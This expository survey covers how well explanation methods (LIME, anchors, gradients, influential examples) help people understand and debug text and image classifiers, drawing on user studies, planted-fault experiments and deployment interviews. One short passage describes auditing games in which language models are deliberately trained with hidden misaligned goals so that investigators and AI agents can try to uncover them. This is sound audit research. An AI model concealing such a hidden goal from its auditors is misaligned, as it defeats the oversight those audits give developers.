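- The similarity-based explanation was the training email whose removal would have lowered the folder's score the most. This was usually also the most similar email, and outlines marked up to five words that the two had in common.

None of the 13 students had a background in computer science. Each student used all three kinds of explanation (a within-subject design), so differences between people couldn't distort the comparison. The students first read 40 emails already in folders, then spent 15 minutes with each kind of explanation, in random order. They worked on paper printouts and thought aloud while they corrected wrong folder assignments and suggested improvements.

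| Explanation | Understood best | Understood least | Liked best | Liked least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Keywords | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Similar email | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

After each 15-minute block, the students had to say which folder the classifier would choose for another email. Nearly all were right after seeing rules or keywords, but only four of 13 were right after seeing similar emails. They also had to say why the classifier had put an email in a particular folder. Most could give a rule, and nearly all could name keywords, but only three came close to a correct answer for similar emails.

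A reader can apply a rule or a list of words to the next email. A similar email is harder to use because the next email will have a different match, which the reader has to guess. In this experiment, the similar emails also gave the wrong idea of how the classifier worked. Both they and the keywords came from naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from separate words and never compares two emails. Some students still liked the similar emails, partly because the text introducing them was informal and began with "Wow!"

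Nobody praised the part of the keyword explanations that listed words counting against the folder. One student wondered whether these words were missing from the email. They were in the email, and the classifier would have been more confident without them. Stumpf and colleagues suggested leaving this list out, or replacing it with words whose absence had made the classifier more confident. For "Spielberg film, not great", the replacement list would contain "dull". They did not test whether people would find absent words easier to understand.

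The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the explanation's form from the effect of the classifier behind it. The rules came from Ripper, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. It put 75 per cent of the emails in the right folder, compared with 60 per cent for naive Bayes. Stumpf and colleagues found no statistical link between accuracy and the students' ratings, but with 13 people they could easily have missed one.

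### What the students wanted to change

The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions. Of these, 53 per cent were about which words the classifier should use or ignore, and 12 per cent were about how much weight a word should have. The kind of explanation influenced what they suggested. Keyword lists led to 69 per cent of the suggestions about weights, while similar emails led to 63 per cent of the suggestions to combine words, such as a first and a last name.

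Students meant some of their feedback to correct the classifier, but it applied to the explanation instead. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword two emails shared. The classifier had used every word, but the explanation displayed only shared words with high weights. A developer who acted on this complaint would be trying to fix a fault the classifier didn't have.

The students were also sometimes wrong about the folders. They disagreed with the classifiers on 28 per cent of the emails, and in about a fifth of these cases the classifier had chosen the same folder as the employee who owned the emails. After the students' corrections, accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent for all three kinds of explanation, so the kind they understood best didn't lead to better results.

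In a second experiment, Stumpf and colleagues turned the students' suggestions about words and weights into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier and tested it on 371 other emails from two of the folders. On average, the constrained classifier did 5 per cent worse with feedback on keywords, and about 3 per cent worse with feedback on similar emails, than a version that had learned only from the corrected folders. Students had often suggested words that the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News, and some constraints forced it to use worse parameters. The crowd workers who repaired the newsgroup classifier with LIME had an easier task, because they only needed to delete words obviously irrelevant to religion.

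### Two tests of simulatability

The students who predicted a folder correctly may simply have known where the email belonged. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to rule out this and other ways of succeeding without understanding the model. They used two tests.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for new inputs. Students first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 other inputs without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions for the same inputs. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measures how useful the explanations were.

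In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's prediction for it, then guess what the model will predict after part of the input has changed. Here too, the students answered twice, the second time with an explanation of the original prediction.

Hase and Bansal describe their experiment as the first to combine four controls:

1. The explanations were for different inputs from the ones the students had to predict. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a student who saw it for a test input could just read off the answer.
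2. The first round provided a baseline with examples but no explanations, because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone.
3. Correct and incorrect predictions were equally common. The text classifier was right about 80.9 per cent of its ordinary test data, so a student who labelled every review correctly would also have matched 80.9 per cent of its predictions on such data. In the balanced test, the same strategy scores 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction changed in half of the cases, so always answering "no change" also scores 50 per cent.
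4. Students had to answer every question. In the earlier experiment on anchors, they could answer "I don't know", which favoured narrow rules.

No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may have contributed to any improvement. This makes it more surprising that the students improved so little on text.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, with different data and a different method. The group gave 2,166 answers in total. Half of the experiment used sentences from film reviews, and the other half used tabular data about people, from which the model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

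Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods of their own. One showed the prototype closest to the input. Another showed a path to the decision boundary, a series of small edits that ended in a different prediction. The third, called composite, combined the other four methods.

### The results for text and tables

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Every answer counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

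| | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Path to the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
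| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's gain on tabular data and the gain from prototypes in the counterfactual test. The prototype result combines answers about text and tables, so it isn't evidence that prototypes help with text in particular. The prototype method is also a separate classifier that produces its own explanations, and it may simply have been easier to predict.

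The intervals are wide because each method had only a few hundred answers. For LIME on text, the interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6. All five intervals for text exclude a gain of 15 points but include a gain of 10, which would raise accuracy from about 63 to 73 per cent and be quite useful in practice. The experiment therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that explanations of text classifiers are useless. It also doesn't reliably rank the methods on text, because the differences between them are much smaller than the uncertainty about each.

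The same caution applies to the contrast between LIME's results on tables and on text. The gains differ by 10.3 points, but if the two results are independent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 13 points either side of that. LIME may work better on tables, but there is too little data to confirm it. About one in 20 comparisons would also be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, even if no explanation had any effect. The two p-values, 0.014 and 0.032, are well above 0.0025, the threshold under the simplest correction for 20 comparisons.

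### Where explanations helped and where they failed

In one counterfactual question, the model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and its prediction stayed the same when the sentence was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a smaller negative one. A student could see that the important positive words were still there and that "bothers" was no worse than "sucks". With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were correct, compared with three of six before the explanations.

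Explanations failed for the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also classified as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. The anchor was "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied once that word was replaced. LIME gave five words, including the three that changed, scores below 0.04 in size, so students had no reason to expect a different prediction. The path to the boundary ended in another altered sentence with a negative prediction, but students couldn't tell whether it resembled the one they were given in the ways that mattered. After seeing explanations, they gave seven correct answers out of 13.

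An anchor is a sufficient condition for a prediction, but this question required knowing which words were necessary for it. Similarly, the film classifier's anchor "Spielberg" shows that the prediction will probably stay positive as long as the name remains, but not what happens when the name is removed.

The tests may have caused some of the failures. Students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples, and many altered sentences were unlike anything in a real review. Hase and Bansal also didn't follow the LIME developers' recommendation to select examples that cover as many of the model's important words as possible.

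### Ratings of explanations

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. On text, LIME had the highest average rating (4.8), although it raised accuracy by only one point. Anchors and the path to the boundary had the lowest (3.9 each).

Higher ratings did not predict more correct answers in the counterfactual test. For text, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tables was similar. A moderate relationship is still possible, since a gain of five points per step would add up over the whole scale. But a developer can't assume that the highest-rated explanation will help users most.

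Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a cheaper test that replaces people with a machine learning model. This model receives inputs with their explanations and learns to predict the output of the model being explained. Its accuracy on new inputs indicates how much useful information the explanations contain. Chen and colleagues report that their results agree with Hase and Bansal's findings, and recommend the method for choosing which explanations to include in a user study. It can't replace a user study, because people may misread an explanation that contains all the information they need.

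### How people misread highlights

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people correctly interpret highlighted words. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with every word shaded in red according to its supposed importance to a sentiment classifier. The shades were actually random. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

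The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people understood the basic idea. But with the same shade, longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they had a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose over the course of the experiment. The workers also judged each shade relative to the others in the sentence.

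Words that expressed strong feelings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason for it to be important. This bias is a serious problem for debugging because shortcuts are often names, punctuation marks or other tokens that shouldn't matter, and readers who discount them may miss the fault even when the highlight is correct.

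Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and again in English with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, and sentence length in two. The effect of emotional words did not appear again in the third experiment, and the German experiment did not test for it.

The third experiment also compared ways of displaying the scores. Bar charts removed the effect of word length because every bar had the same width. Another version, which adjusted the shades to compensate for people's errors in the first experiment, stopped the ratings from drifting over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither display corrected most of the other biases.

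### Fidelity, speed and trust

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on film reviews and found that different kinds of explanation do best on different measures. The study used 50,000 reviews from IMDb and a support vector machine that was right 86.3 per cent of the time. It first measured fidelity, which is how often a simple model built to imitate the classifier agrees with it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a logistic regression, which explains predictions with word weights, agreed with the classifier on 99 per cent of the reviews. A decision tree, which explains them with rules, agreed on 76 per cent.

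Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rules. However, their classifier was linear, so it added up word weights as logistic regression does. This strongly favours word weights in the comparison, and the result might not hold for a neural network that depends on combinations of words.

They then asked 42 people recruited online to label reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations from four methods. Response times fell most with anchors. But people were more satisfied with logistic regression and the decision tree (both 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5) than with anchors and LIME (both 2.6). When asked which explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 people chose logistic regression and only one chose anchors. Several explained their choice by saying that the words sounded relevant to films.

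None of these results measures simulatability, because the participants judged the reviews themselves and did not have to predict the classifier's output. An explanation can help people judge a review faster by hinting at the answer, without helping them understand the model. The trust ratings are evidence of plausibility, so an explanation that correctly identified "Spielberg" as the reason for a positive prediction might be rated poorly.

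### A later test with language models

In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) asked three crowd workers per example to predict a model's output. They built their classifiers on language models such as RoBERTa and BART. The classifiers compare each text with learned prototypes and display the closest training examples as explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Does the sentence answer the question? |
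|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Guided backpropagation (another gradient method) | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

These figures are much higher than Hase and Bansal's, but the test was much easier to pass without understanding the model. Workers saw explanations of the same predictions they had to guess, and Xie and colleagues don't report balancing correct and incorrect predictions. Their best film-review model was right 97 per cent of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and labelled every sentence correctly would have matched it more often than the workers did. The low scores with random prototypes suggest that many workers relied on the examples on the screen instead of reading the sentence. If so, the test measured how well the closest examples revealed the predicted class.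 The lead over LIME is also small given how few workers took part.

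## Planted faults: which explanations find a known error

A person can predict a classifier's outputs fairly well without knowing what is wrong with it, so tests of simulatability are weak evidence about whether an explanation helps with debugging. Testing whether explanations reveal faults is hard with ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of their faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault by altering the training data or the model, check that the model has it, and see whether an explanation reveals it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they trained their wolf classifier on pictures with snow.

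Whether an explanation helps someone find a planted fault depends on what they already know. Someone who suspects that a film classifier favours Spielberg can pick reviews that mention him and check whether his name gets a high score. Someone without that suspicion has to notice the name among many other words, in whichever reviews they happen to read. Most planted-fault experiments test whether an explanation can confirm a suspected fault, although debugging often starts without a suspicion.

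### Shortcut tokens in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested methods that score words. One of their examples is a film-review sentence that contains the name "eastwood". Of four common methods applied to the same BERT classifier, one gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

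To find out which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts made of tokens that did not occur in the original data. They used three types:

- single token: one token marks the first class and another marks the second;
- token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also in the text;
- ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

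The last two imitate natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little.

The data were sentences from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), complete film reviews (IMDb, about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, of which 9 per cent were toxic. Bastings and colleagues copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each copy's label according to the shortcut. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For shortcuts with several tokens, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that an unfamiliar token alone was not enough to identify an altered text.

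They then trained a recurrent network (an LSTM) and BERT on the mixed data. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The shortcut must therefore have determined the predictions. On ordinary test texts, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the usual test would not have revealed the fault.

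The main measure was precision:

precision = average over test texts of (planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

where k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. These are the results for SST2:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95% | 50% | 51% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
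| Gradient × input | 100% | 76% | 92% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 87% | 71% | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The first two methods differ only in how they turn a word's gradient, which has one value per embedding dimension, into a single score. Gradient length is the square root of the sum of the squared values, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. For ordered pairs, gradient × input was the best method in the table on the LSTM and the worst on BERT, while the reverse was true of gradient length.

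A simple test can also make a method look more reliable than it is. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single token every time in all three datasets, but its precision for the token in context fell to 35 per cent on the long IMDb reviews. LIME was the most consistent method. With 3,000 altered copies per text, its precision was between 59 and 100 per cent in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and shortcut.

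Details that papers often leave out had large effects. Scoring a word by the average of its gradient instead of the gradient's length lowered precision on BERT from almost 100 per cent to between 34 and 46 per cent, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. With the average, a reader of the Wikipedia comments would have had to go through more than 40 tokens on average to reach the single planted one, instead of seeing it at the top. For integrated gradients, 1,000 steps were hardly better than 100, but the baseline mattered. On BERT, a baseline of padding tokens gave 79 per cent precision for the single token in SST2 and only 14 per cent for the ordered pair.

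Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output. Other researchers had dismissed this method because its scores are never negative and so don't show which class a word supports. The recommendation is based on a single training run per model. It also seems to conflict with the results of Kamp and colleagues, who found that plain gradients give much higher scores to tokens in certain positions. But the models Kamp and colleagues tested had learned nothing, and a shortcut that always determines the label may be strong enough to outweigh this position bias, though a weaker shortcut might not be.

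### Four kinds of fault in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) covered more kinds of fault, but only input-based explanations of image classifiers. It compared 15 methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

| Fault | How they planted it | Effect on the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | Highlights on the background |
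| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Little visible change |
| Damaged model | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | Hardly any change for some methods |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | Often similar to those of a suitable model |

Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity of two sets of highlights with an index that is 1 for identical images. For the shortcut, they compared each method's highlights with an ideal map that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second map, and the paper presents these scores as evidence that the methods identify the fault. But this map was weighted by the method's own highlights for the background without an animal, so a method could score well just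 by being consistent. One method scored 0.98 on the second map and 0.075 on the first.

The test for wrong labels compared the highlights for a training image in two models, one trained with the image's correct label and one with a wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so nobody could have picked out the mislabelled images from the highlights. Self-influence, which Koh and Liang used to find flipped labels in a spam filter's training data, is better suited to this fault.

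Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The participants saw images, predictions and highlights from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a normal model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background, and 1 or 2 for one trained with wrong labels.

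The wrong-label model got the lowest ratings, although its highlights contained almost no sign of the fault. The participants mostly relied on the predictions, since anyone who knows dogs can see when a predicted breed is wrong. When the model relied on a shortcut, most participants noticed that the highlights were not where they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on explanations in a task they know nothing about.

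### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues explained only test inputs that contained the planted tokens. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut will mostly read explanations of inputs without it. If 4 per cent of film reviews mention Spielberg, the probability that at least one of ten randomly chosen reviews mentions him is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34. If none does, even perfectly faithful word scores for all ten reviews don't reveal the fault. Starting with the classifier's mistakes helps only if the shortcut has already caused some of them.

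Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the signal and calculated

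spurious score = share of these images that the model then assigns to the marked class

They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared three kinds of explanation: highlights, concept scores and rankings of training images.

For the highlights, they used the same similarity index as in 2020. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

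| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model, tagged image: similarity to the same map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean model, untagged image: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that highlights can confirm a suspected shortcut. The clean model did not use the tag, so the second row shows how often highlights would raise a false alarm. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the map slightly better for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The methods partly highlight whatever is conspicuous, including a tag. None of them reliably revealed the blur, even in blurred images.

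Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that highlights of ordinary images don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The numbers clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. The two models' gradient highlights did differ, since their similarity was 0.37, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But a developer normally has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and a difference alone doesn't show which model is faulty or why.

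The concept scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the highlights did. When the researchers tested only medical concepts such as the wrist, the faulty and clean models looked alike.

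They ranked training images with influence functions, computed on a simpler model that imitated the network. When a test image had a planted signal, more of the top-ranked images for the faulty model had the same signal. This worked even for the blur, which the other methods struggled with. But the developer has to choose a blurred test image and then notice what the top training images have in common.

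Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
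| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which is still not a rejection. People who saw influential training images gave the clean model a 3 as well.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to this result. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective. Both papers compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This comparison can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but only a study with people can show whether anyone would notice it.

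### Highlights inside training examples

Readers of influential training examples have to work out what the examples have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, try to make this easier by highlighting the important words in the training examples themselves. One version takes the gradient of an example's influence with respect to the words in it:

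score of the words in training example xᵢ = ∇ I(xᵢ, z_test), with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

In one illustration, a classifier has learned to associate exclamation marks with toxic tweets. For the tweet "yo! that's sick", the explanation might show "shut up!" as an influential training example, with the exclamation mark highlighted.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the approach on natural shortcuts in BERT classifiers. Some IMDb reviews mention the reviewer's rating, such as "6/10". Inverting the rating flipped 34 per cent of the predictions, which confirmed that the classifier used it. They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for a test review. They also measured how often the methods revealed the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference, using HANS pairs that the model had misclassified.

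| Method | Ratings found | Word overlap found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78% | – |
| Influential examples | 0% | 32.0% |
| Influential examples with gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Similar examples with gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similar examples with integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similar examples with a word classifier | 99% | – |

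The word classifier in the last row is a logistic regression that learns which words distinguish the most similar training examples from the least similar ones. Influential examples alone revealed no ratings because that version counted all their words equally, and more common words presumably obscured the numbers. Ordinary word scores did not help detect word overlap, as in Han and colleagues' experiment.

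The best method for each shortcut chose training examples by similarity rather than influence. This weakens the evidence, because reviews similar to one with a rating may also contain ratings whether or not the model uses them. Here, only the separate test with inverted ratings established whether it did. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend such a test as the last step for any suspected shortcut.

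They also depended on test data that contained the shortcut. All 100 test reviews had a rating, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building such a test set the biggest challenge. Still, the team reports previously undescribed shortcuts. One was punctuation in a collection of hate speech, though word scores alone also revealed it. Another was the wording of questions in BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, and only the methods using training examples revealed it. In a small study with NLP researchers, the combination worked better than either type of explanation alone.

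Bastings and colleagues report that in another experiment the same team found single planted tokens in SST2 with only 12 to 13 per cent accuracy. They attribute the low accuracy to the team's use of averaged gradients, which also did badly in their own tests on BERT.

### Planted and natural faults

The planted tokens were much easier to learn than most natural shortcuts. About one in six training texts contained a shortcut, and it always indicated the right label. The name "Spielberg" occurs in 4 per cent of the film reviews, some of which are unfavourable, and the model weighs it against other words. The image experiments also used extreme cases. A model counted as faulty only if adding the signal changed more than 85 per cent of its predictions, whereas inverting a natural rating changed 34 per cent. The two measures differ, but they suggest that a method may find planted shortcuts and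 miss weaker natural ones.

Planted tokens are also easy to recognise. A reader who sees a made-up token at the top of a list knows that something is wrong, while "Spielberg" looks normal in a film review. Planted shortcuts also tend to suit the explanations under test. Bastings and colleagues left out word overlap and grammatical patterns because a reader could hardly recognise them from highlights. This is sensible for comparing word-scoring methods, but it doesn't measure how many natural faults those methods would miss. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) warns that results from current tests might not transfer to real debugging, and proposes a shared collection of carefully designed faulty models.

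### Hidden faults in language models

With large language models, the planted fault can be a goal or a habit instead of a token. In an auditing game, developers train a model to have a hidden fault and investigators try to find it. Anthropic has released an open replication of the model from its auditing game so that others can test their methods on it. Its researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activations, and tested whether the answers could uncover misaligned behaviour introduced by fine-tuning.

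Investigators who have the training data can search it for examples that would teach the suspected behaviour, as with example-based explanations. Outsiders rarely have this access. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, describes natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into sentences. In an automated test, AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with these translations did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data. Their success shows that the sentences contained useful clues, but not that each one faithfully described the activations behind it.

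### A theorem on informative explanations

The experiments by Bastings and colleagues and by Adebayo and colleagues did not test anchors or adversarial changes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of explanations in a theoretical paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask whether gradients, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals can reveal anything about a very complex model, even when computed perfectly.

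They start with a set F of functions that the model f might be, given what the reader already knows. Seeing the prediction for an input x₀, and then its explanation E, narrows this set:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which E(f, x₀) is also a correct explanation

The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

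Rₙ(F) = expected value of max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs and each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1. Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best function in the set can fit random labels. If an explanation doesn't lower it, the model could still do practically anything on other inputs.

Suppose a reader knows that a model is a straight line and that its output for x = 2 is 1. Many lines pass through this point, so the gradient is informative because it identifies the right one. If the line can have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at x = 2 shows only the direction of a ripple. The general proof for gradients uses the same idea. It takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only very close to x₀, so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The function still fits the labels as well as before, so the complexity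 stays the same.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with bounded gradients that change slowly |
| Shapley values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | a tree of any depth |
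| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A perfect anchor and the closest counterfactual are informative because they guarantee the model's output for a whole region. If the closest input with a different prediction is five units away, every input less than five units away gets the same prediction as the original. In practice, programs usually return a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, and anchor searches accept a precision of 0.95. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for audits and regulation unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little for nearby inputs.

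The results depend heavily on F. The success of gradient length on BERT suggests that trained networks, unlike arbitrary differentiable functions, are regular enough for gradients to be useful. The proofs also assume continuous features. Shapley values for x₀ depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. With continuous features, random inputs almost never share an exact value with x₀, so a deep tree can fit them freely. If the features are the presence or absence of words, almost every text shares some values with x₀, and this proof no longer works.

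The definition is also stricter than the word "informative" suggests. An anchor that covers half of all inputs and is right for 99.9 per cent of them counts as uninformative for trees of any depth, because a tree's exceptions to the anchor could fall exactly on the n random inputs. Yet a reader who applied the anchor to new inputs would almost always predict the model's output correctly. The evidence that the planted tokens determined the predictions was also an accuracy over many test texts, at least 99.7 per cent, with no guarantee for any particular text.

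## Why word scores dominate practice in language tasks

Organisations use input-based explanations far more than the other three families, although none of the four performed clearly best in the user experiments or the tests with planted faults. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations and found that feature importance, their term for input-based explanation, was by far the most popular technique.

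### Who uses explanations

About twenty of the people interviewed were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't use explanations yet. Most of them struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs, and several hoped explanations would help. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how they had used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company.

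Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments:

| Purpose of the model | Explanation | Readers | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers | Sensitivity |
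| Smile detection | Feature importance | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Sentiment of posts | Feature importance | Engineers | Distance |
| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers | Distance |
| Objects in images | Adversarial change | Engineers | Distance |

Feature importance appears in six of the eight rows. The readers are engineers in five rows and staff who work with the model's output in the other three. No row lists the people affected by the decisions, such as loan applicants. The organisations said this was because explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could leak private data. None of the organisations reported deploying a global explanation.

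### Three companies

Only two of the eight models clearly work on text. The company that flags malicious reviews, which the study calls Organisation A, mainly helps financial institutions explain credit decisions based on tables of data. For reviews, it uses integrated gradients to highlight the word that most influenced the prediction, and a human moderator sees the highlight next to the flagged text. For its credit models, Organisation A prefers Shapley values to LIME because LIME gave unexpected explanations that didn't match human intuition. Judging explanations this way tests their plausibility and can lead people to reject a correct one. For example, the newsgroup classifier did rely on the word "Posting" to identify messages about atheism, although this is counterintuitive.

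Organisation E runs online forums and labels posts as positive or negative. Its engineers take a misclassified post and look for the fewest word changes that produce the right label. They compute the gradient for each word and start by changing the words with the highest values. In "Spielberg film, not great", "Spielberg" has the highest gradient towards the positive class. The search would start with that word, and replacing it with another director's name would correct the label at once. Starting from misclassified posts helps, because a search that started from the correctly classified Scorsese review missed this shortcut.

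The table lists this case under feature importance, but the engineers use the word scores only to decide where to look for the smallest change that changes the prediction. If we classify the eight deployments by purpose, five are input-based and two are adversarial.

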